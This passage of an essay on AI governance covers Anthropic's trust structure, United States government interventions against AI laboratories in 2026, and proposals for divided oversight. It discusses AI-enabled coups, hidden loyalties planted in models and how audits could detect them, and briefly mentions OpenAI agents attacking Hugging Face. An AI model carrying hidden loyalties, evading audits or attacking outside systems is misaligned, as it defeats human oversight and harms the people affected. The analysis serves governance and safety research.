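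The turnover has also changed the trustees' expertise. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that the trust has lost its AI safety experts. By the time of the filing, Shah's colleagues were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought that the other three might understand foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of an AI system, though he added that Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge a technical risk have to rely on experts, and the most readily available ones work for Anthropic.

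The clearest evidence against the trustees is how long they left a board seat empty. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority, more than a year before the deadline. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned 38 days later. The trustees could have restored their majority by appointing one person, but loops found the seat still vacant in October. For over four months the board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the company's rules Amodei could break most ties.

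Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that two of the trust's five seats were empty until Stubbs joined in October. One was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. That seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, who became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to be Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

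Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company, and his experience would make him an obvious candidate for the job. But the ban on financial interests is meant to give trustees no reason to please Anthropic, and the prospect of a senior post there gives them one. Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive, because a lenient auditor could expect more work from the plants. Anthropic could reduce the temptation by refusing to hire trustees for several years after they leave the trust.

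Some evidence suggests that the trust does have influence. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust appears to have elected both, so its choices affect who examines the company's risks. The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of one of its models. Their advice may have influenced the decision, or the company may have planned to limit the release anyway. The trust is not known to have removed a director or forced Anthropic to do something its leaders opposed, and only a case like that would show how effective its legal powers are.

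### Who can stop whom

The balance between the trust, the founders and the employees works differently depending on who is dangerous.

| Who acts dangerously | Who can stop it inside Anthropic | Where the chain stops |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | The board, most of which the trust elects | The trustees, unless founders and employees overrule them |
| The trustees | Founders and employees together | Founders and employees, or a court |
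| Founders who disagree | A majority of the founders, or else Class A shareholders | Class A shareholders, on general votes only |
| Trustees and founders together | Nobody with enough votes | Courts and governments |

If Amodei secretly planned to use an unreleased model to sabotage a rival and the trustees found out, their four directors could dismiss him without the support of the founders or investors, and the trustees could replace any who refused. He would need most of his co-founders as well as the employees to overrule the trust and save his job. This is a real check on a chief executive acting alone, but it is much weaker when one of the four seats is empty. Amodei probably couldn't break a tie over his own dismissal, because the rule excludes votes in which he has a conflict of interest, but a tied vote would normally leave him in office. He could also use his deciding vote earlier,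 for instance to block an investigation.

Trustees could do harm by handing Anthropic to someone worse. If an outsider bribed most of them, they could replace the four directors with people who would appoint the outsider's choice as chief executive. The annual elections would offer little protection, because the corrupt trustees would cast the votes. The founders and employees could overrule them, and the company or its long-term shareholders could ask a court to enforce the trust's purpose. A court would be less useful against trustees who were honest but reckless, since a bad choice of director isn't necessarily a breach of the trust. The prospectus also provides for the case where someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtains Class T. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit. However, the outsider's own directors would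 interpret those rules.

The seven founders vote their 50.1% as a block, so four of them can usually settle a disagreement. If no majority forms, because some abstain or an even number remain and split equally, their Class F shares vote in the same proportions as Class A. A proposal with 60% of the Class A votes then gets 60% of the founders' votes too, so the public shareholders decide the outcome, though they still have no say over the trust's four directors. A deadlock among the founders would therefore strengthen the trust and also make it harder to overrule.

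Class F disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The trustees would gain power just as the founders stopped being a check on them, and they would still choose their own successors.

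The structure has no safeguard against the last case. The trustees and founders together elect every director, so no shareholder could outvote them if they agreed to misuse a model or shared a mistaken belief that a risk was worth taking. They could come to share such a belief without conspiring, because the founders helped choose the first trustees for their judgment about AI and must have hoped that they would see the mission in much the same way. Employees could refuse to work or warn outsiders, as long as the company still needed them and they knew what was happening. Shareholders could sue, but a lawsuit may take years. Only a government could act quickly against the whole leadership, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

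## The United States government as overseer of AI laboratories in 2026

A government can overrule a laboratory's founders, trustees and directors, and the United States began to do so in 2026. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system, in which companies need official permission before they release a model. President Donald Trump's administration denies running one. Its interventions that year began with procurement law and ended with a request that had no known legal force. With each intervention, outsiders could see less of the administration's reasoning.

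### Two restrictions the Pentagon refused to accept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

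In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security, labelling it a supply chain risk and shutting it out of government work, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

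Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Both men justified their actions on social media by accusing the company of trying to strong-arm the armed forces.

The law that Hegseth cited lets him exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national security system. He must first consult officials, determine in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees what the risk is. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth didn't describe any milder measures he had considered. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the announcements. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.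 Two days after the memorandum's date, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts made of the Pentagon's reasons

Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the designation on 26 March, according to an appeal brief by Anthropic (2026), and ruled against the government on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had hidden access to Claude. It had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had not let the company respond first. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

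Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second procurement law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

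Trump had appointed both judges in the majority (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026), so the vote fits Levinson and Pildes's account of party loyalty. But the court had already given another reason in April, one that judges could give under any president, when it declined to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

The two courts disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon, but the lawsuits made the government give its reasons and abandon some that it couldn't support. Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued.

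The Pentagon has a good democratic argument too. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what happens to the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

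But Anthropic's refusal was a weak veto. Hegseth told the company that none of his many other suppliers had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The government can replace a laboratory that refuses alone, as an officer can replace one soldier who won't march. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they acted in a personal capacity and couldn't commit their employers.

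### The June order and the withdrawn models

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it invoked no existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one.

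On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which have legal force, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. A company that can't reliably tell foreign users from American ones can only obey such a ban safely by withdrawing the model for everyone.

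The public learned little about what officials knew. An unnamed senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Two weeks later the administration restored access for companies it selected (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review, and the models returned the next day (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). An outsider can't judge from these reports whether Fable 5 had been dangerous, or what made it acceptable 18 days later.

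A court would probably have been too slow to help. In the Pentagon dispute, 27 days passed between Hegseth's announcement and Lin's first order against it, whereas the two models were unavailable for 19 days. A company has little reason to sue if it expects its models back within weeks and will need the government's goodwill for its next model.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the administration's treatment of OpenAI showed that it was not singling out Anthropic, as one might have suspected after the Pentagon dispute. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to users whom the government had vetted. Risk analysts at RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's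 *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become compulsory in practice within a month.

### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that by July the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models, which the laboratories had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still refusing to release information about it in early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*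 (2026).

The government may also have blocked models that the public never heard about. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the government has rejected or pulled back several, and compares its methods to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or explain what was wrong with them.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A company that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and a description of a dangerous ability may help criminals. Neither reason applies to the standard a model has to meet, the name of the official who decides, or the appeals process. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike, and voters can't credit or blame a president for decisions they don't know about.

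Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and criticizes it for acting only after the fact, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about that power, because officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety.

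A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a dispute like the one with the Pentagon, where Anthropic's agreement was worth up to 200 million dollars. Suppose that refusing the Pentagon's terms would lose the company the full 200 million and carry a 10% chance that officials would delay its next model, at a cost of 5 billion. The possible delay would raise the expected cost of refusing from 200 million to 700 million, even if nobody made a threat. There is no public evidence that the administration has used its vetting in this way. But Lin found that the administration had used a security law to punish a critic, so the laboratories have some reason to fear that it would misuse vetting too.

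### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had already told the government. According to VandeHei, these two companies and Google informed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the United States. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

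The NSA asked three companies, including Anthropic and Google, to stop their AI-powered cryptography research, and all three paused it, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed people and published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November.

On 2 December the NSA urged faster upgrades to encryption and acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some systems now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). In a joint statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, but they didn't mention that they had slowed their own. The public learned about that pause from leaks. The companies had consulted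 the government closely on what to disclose and when, and the two issued coordinated statements that day to calm the public, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Such coordination can prevent panic, but it also means that the government agrees with the companies it oversees on what the public is told.

The NSA probably understood the danger better than the officials in the other two episodes understood theirs. The companies had brought their findings to the NSA, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models for such dangers. He calls the pause "smart, proactive thinking". Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, which would be a good reason to limit who does it. Sam Altman also said the government was right to make decisions about research into code-breaking.

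The critics think the policy will fail. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months when, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

The NSA is considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A company can ask a judge to strike down a formal requirement, but it would have very little to challenge in court if the government only made a request.

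The NSA also has an interest in getting a first look, because it reads foreign messages and could exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. So far the NSA has publicly favored repair. Its December warning encouraged everyone to replace the vulnerable encryption, which made the weaknesses less useful to spies. But a future director could choose differently, and outsiders might not find out for years. The NSA is also a customer of the companies it oversees. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, was still defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

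### The case for and against the state at the top

| Government action | Power it used | Reasons the public could see | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding Anthropic from government work | Two procurement laws and a presidential order | Social media posts, then a memorandum released in court | Two courts, which disagreed |
| Making Anthropic withdraw two models | Export controls | An unnamed official's account | No known ruling |
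| Limiting who could use GPT-5.6 | A request | Very little | No known ruling |
| Pausing cryptography research | A request | A general warning and leaks | No known ruling |

A government has a stronger claim to authority than any laboratory. Its leaders face elections, judges can order them to stop, and they owe a duty to the whole public rather than to investors. It can also act against a company whose founders and trustees all share the same mistake. OpenAI failed to stop its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which shows why someone outside a company may need that power.

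These advantages depend on people being able to find out what the government did. A court reviewed the Pentagon's reasons because there was a formal decision and a company willing to challenge it. When the government makes a request and both sides keep it quiet, neither judges nor voters learn of it. The government then keeps the authority that comes from being accountable, even though it has lost much of that accountability.

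The state is also a poor guard against its own misuse of AI. Requiring official permission to release a model makes it harder for a reckless chief executive to act alone, but it is no safeguard when the government itself is the user. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted a model without contractual limits on surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing. The head of a laboratory refused, although laboratory heads are among the insiders an overseer is supposed to restrain. Forethought also lists heads of state among the likely plotters of an AI-enabled coup.

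The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and it would be unfair to treat the request as a plan for repression. Laws on surveillance and the use of force would still have applied. But somebody has to notice when an agency breaks those laws, and Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude even while the restrictions were in place.

### Other public bodies

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It can investigate the companies without help from the Pentagon or the NSA, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* its commissioners have answered to the same president as those agencies, so they are unlikely to restrain him.

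State attorneys general don't owe their jobs to the president, so they could still sue a favoured laboratory if Washington protected it. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October over alleged harms to ChatGPT's users, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California sued separately in November. These cases may reveal how OpenAI tests its models, but because they are against companies, they won't establish why Commerce withdrew Fable 5 or what the NSA does with the weaknesses it hears about first.

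## Proposals for several overseers of AI laboratories

Lawsuits by state attorneys general usually come after the harm, and most federal agencies answer to one president. Several proposals would therefore divide oversight among a laboratory's own staff, outside auditors, rival companies and different branches of government, so that each could block some of the others. The most detailed, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, recommends ways to stop a leader from seizing power. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But removing some of them, such as government contract conditions that software enforces, would require another party's consent.

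### Remedies against a coup from inside

| Remedy | Who checks whom | What the checker must see | What a corrupt checker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that bind leaders | Security staff check executives | Who used which model, and for what | Let an executive use an unrestricted model |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outside auditors check the laboratory | The model's internals, training data and code | Approve a disloyal model |
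| Shared access | Staff, auditors and legislators check whoever controls the best models | What those models can do, including unreleased ones | Misuse or leak a dangerous ability |
| Several suppliers | Each company's systems check the others' | What the other systems are doing | Turn its own share of the machines |

A laboratory describes how a model should behave in a document called a model specification, and trains the model to follow it. Forethought's researchers want these documents to forbid models from helping with a coup. Under such a rule, a model that builds other models would refuse to give them hidden loyalties, even if the chief executive ordered it to.

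Such a rule achieves little if the chief executive can use a copy without that training. Laboratories could avoid making unrestricted copies, or require several people's permission to use one and log every request. Reviewers would then look for patterns across many sessions, because a plot may consist of requests that each look innocent. Someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in military software, for example, may want to repair them or exploit them. Requiring joint permission also does little if the chief executive can dismiss everyone who gives it. And if the rules slow down ordinary work too much, a leader can easily argue for dropping them.

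Auditors looking for hidden loyalties need far more than access to the finished model. Forethought's researchers would also give them the training data, the code that produced that data and the full record of changes to the code, since planting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that leave traces there. If a company refuses outsiders this much access, its own staff could do the deeper audit and outsiders a shallower one, but the main auditors would then work for the insider the audit is meant to guard against.

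The laboratory could also take a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from its contents, and store it in several places. Checking the model against its fingerprint later would reveal tampering, but not whether the model was loyal to begin with. To test the whole system, a team would try to plant a loyalty in a model under realistic conditions and see whether anyone noticed. This resembles Rahman's secret tests for lazy monitors.

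Forethought's researchers would share some AI abilities more widely than others, because each additional holder makes a coup harder but a leak more likely. They would let many people use models that are good at political strategy, including every major party, so that none gains an overwhelming advantage. They would give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and have several groups check that the defenders repair the weaknesses they find. They would restrict access to weapons design and have several government bodies oversee it. They strongly recommend against leaving a dangerous ability with a single holder, as would happen if only the NSA got a first look at code-breaking results.

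Buying from several suppliers helps only if their machines can resist one another. Suppose an army buys a third of its robots from each of three companies, and each company has an independent 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. With a single supplier, the risk of a coup would be 5%. With three, if a coup needs two of the fleets, the risk is at most about 0.7%, because two companies would have to be disloyal and work together. But if one fleet is enough, the risk rises to 14%, because any of the three could start a coup. Three suppliers also offer no protection against a president whom all three fleets obey. Forethought's researchers therefore add a rule that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

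### One national project or several

The same reasoning applies to the companies that build the models. Some American proposals would merge them into one national project, like the Manhattan Project. According to Hadshar and Davidson's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), a single project could pool resources and would give spies fewer targets. It might also end the race between Western companies, though its effect on the race with China is uncertain. A faster American project could widen the lead over China, reducing the pressure to hurry, or it could prompt China to speed up.

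Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that merging the companies would be bad, because it would concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* explains how. A single project would know far more than anyone else about planting and detecting hidden loyalties, so no outsider could audit it properly. Its own audits would be unreliable too, since the AI systems carrying them out might be disloyal. With no competitors for customers, it would have less reason to share its best models. The government and the army would depend on it for everything, and one hidden flaw could affect every system they used.

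The case for a single project is stronger when the danger is an accident or a theft, because one failure anywhere may cause a disaster. If each project has an independent 10% chance of losing its model to spies, the chance that at least one of three projects loses its model is 27%. Having more projects also raises the chance that one of them builds a system nobody can control. However, a government might be able to protect several projects as well as it protects one.

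With several projects, there are also several directors who might try to seize power. If each has a 5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one of three does is 14%, as with the robot suppliers. Three projects are safer than a single one whose director nobody could stop, but only if the other two can stop about two-thirds of attempts. They could plausibly do so if their models were almost as good and they could see what was happening, but probably not if one project were a year ahead and worked in secret.

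Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on safeguards both for a single AI project and for several. For a single project, Forethought's later report suggests oversight by courts, legislative committees and, ideally, allied countries. It also suggests letting several organisations sell access to the project's models and ensuring that no official inside the project has too much power to act alone.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also explores a project run jointly by several governments. The series is unfinished, and Forethought does not plan to continue it. One of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Joint control could prevent any one president from directing the project alone if the treaty let the partners block decisions. But the government hosting the project's computers could send soldiers to seize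 them, whatever the treaty said.

### Agreed limits on capability

Rival laboratories could also agree to restrain one another. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development and suggested a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

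The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit would set the lowest perplexity allowed until people could monitor models of that ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's results and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises perplexity as a research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.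 The measure is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A laboratory could stop the first stage just short of the limit and make the model much more capable in the second.

A better measure would still need someone to check it. By Becker and Stigler's condition, a laboratory that would gain 5 billion dollars by breaking the limit and lose 20 billion if caught is deterred only if it faces at least a 25% chance of being caught. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman named no checker, no penalty and no first limit, so a rival can't estimate the chance of being caught or the resulting loss. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Without a checker, a company that pauses can't tell whether its competitors have paused too.

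Agreed limits could make a coup harder by letting slower laboratories catch up, since a leading laboratory has less chance of overpowering everyone else when several rivals have equally good models. This works only if the limits also cover the models that laboratories keep for themselves. Even then, the limits wouldn't show who is using a permitted model or for what.

### When restraint looks like collusion

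On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging laboratories to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In his reply, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards and warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued, claiming that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of subscriptions.

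The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer argues that private agreements between powerful companies themselves endanger safety. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone. The companies could cite the same statement as evidence that they need an agreement.

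Courts have trouble telling a safety agreement from a cartel because both can require the same conduct. Suppose two laboratories agree to hold back their new models for three months. The delay gives the public time to prepare if the models are dangerous, but subscribers wait for nothing if the companies only want to spend less on competing. A court would have to work out the companies' motives or the size of a danger that the companies understand better than anyone else.

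Safety is also a weak defense in American antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a group of engineers justified its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the law does not let judges ask whether competition is good or bad.

Pachocki's version may be easier to defend, because Kaplan says laboratories could adopt it individually. A published limit could act as a focal point, but the more reliably laboratories follow it, the more it may look like a tacit agreement. Kofman and Lawarrée's inspectors stay honest partly because the principal keeps them from talking to each other. But laboratories have to talk to agree on limits, which also gives them a chance to collude.

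Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. If every laboratory has to slow down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, but a fixed ceiling lets the others catch up, so a leader gives up more by proposing a ceiling.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Public permission would make it easier to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. But officials could then approve agreements that suited them and prosecute others, so the companies' ability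 to check one another would depend partly on the government.

OpenAI's position contains the same tension. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, but they also ask competitors to agree on limits. The two aims are compatible if the agreement covers only dangerous abilities and laboratories still compete on everything else. Somebody outside the companies would have to check that the agreement covered nothing more.

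### Evaluators who need the laboratory's permission

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that each leading laboratory let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and the evaluators had begun work by November.

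Evaluators inside the company could notice things that an auditor who visits once a year would miss. But unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, these evaluators are there because the company invited them. A company that dislikes their findings could stop inviting them, and without a law their main recourse would be to tell the public.

A company can limit what an outside evaluator publishes about it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason when the aim is to avoid a race.

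METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This is useful because readers at least know what they are taking on trust. But they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR says much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation. A legislator who wanted a second opinion would need one from someone else with the same access.

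*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Several evaluators can expose one another's mistakes, but if they all hope to be invited back next year, they share a reason to be lenient, and adding more evaluators won't remove it. Gujarat dealt with this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. A similar scheme for AI would have to stop laboratories from choosing their evaluators, and few organisations have the skills to qualify.

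According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House and the heads of several companies agreed in September on four layers of oversight, including outside audits and scrutiny by boards, but the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and wider measures to pace AI development. If the law required evaluators, a company could no longer send them away. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and thinks companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

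Those last two conditions are the most relevant to the regress because they would let people act when the federal overseer fails. If a president's officials protected a favoured laboratory, a state could still regulate it and an injured person could still sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both conditions but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. For example, a company can lose no more than it owns, even if the damage is many times greater. Neither condition would help much after a successful coup.

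### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

All these overseers are people or institutions, and an insider with a loyal AI workforce might act before any of them could respond. Another proposal is to make the AI workforce refuse to help the insider. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Forethought's researchers recommend a similar rule and also want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

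This would restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers and officials. Machines might even be better than people at resisting a coup. Plotters succeed partly because each soldier is afraid to resist alone, whereas a thousand copies of a model trained to refuse would probably all refuse without having to coordinate first.

This uniformity is also the main weakness. If a thousand soldiers each had an independent 1% chance of refusing an illegal order, at least one would almost certainly refuse. A thousand copies of one model are more like a single soldier, so if there is a 5% chance that someone has tampered with the model's training, there is a 5% chance that the whole force will obey.

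A lawful order can also be dangerous. Planting a hidden loyalty may not be a crime, so Forethought's researchers want separate rules against it. In Hungary, Fidesz captured the courts mostly through laws that its majority had properly passed, and an AI system that obeyed every valid law would have helped the party do it. When the law is unclear, the system also needs a rule for whose interpretation to follow. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders as a result. A rule to follow the courts would help only while the courts were independent.

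Whoever trains the system decides how it handles these cases, and could also make it obey one person while appearing to follow the law. Law-following AI moves the problem of oversight from the people who give orders to the people who control training. Forethought's researchers would divide training among separate human teams, even once AI could do all of it, and have several people review every piece of code. This would make it hard for a single engineer or executive to plant a secret loyalty in the model. Someone with authority over all the teams could still reorganise them or replace their members, so who can dismiss the trainers matters as much as the rules they put into the model.
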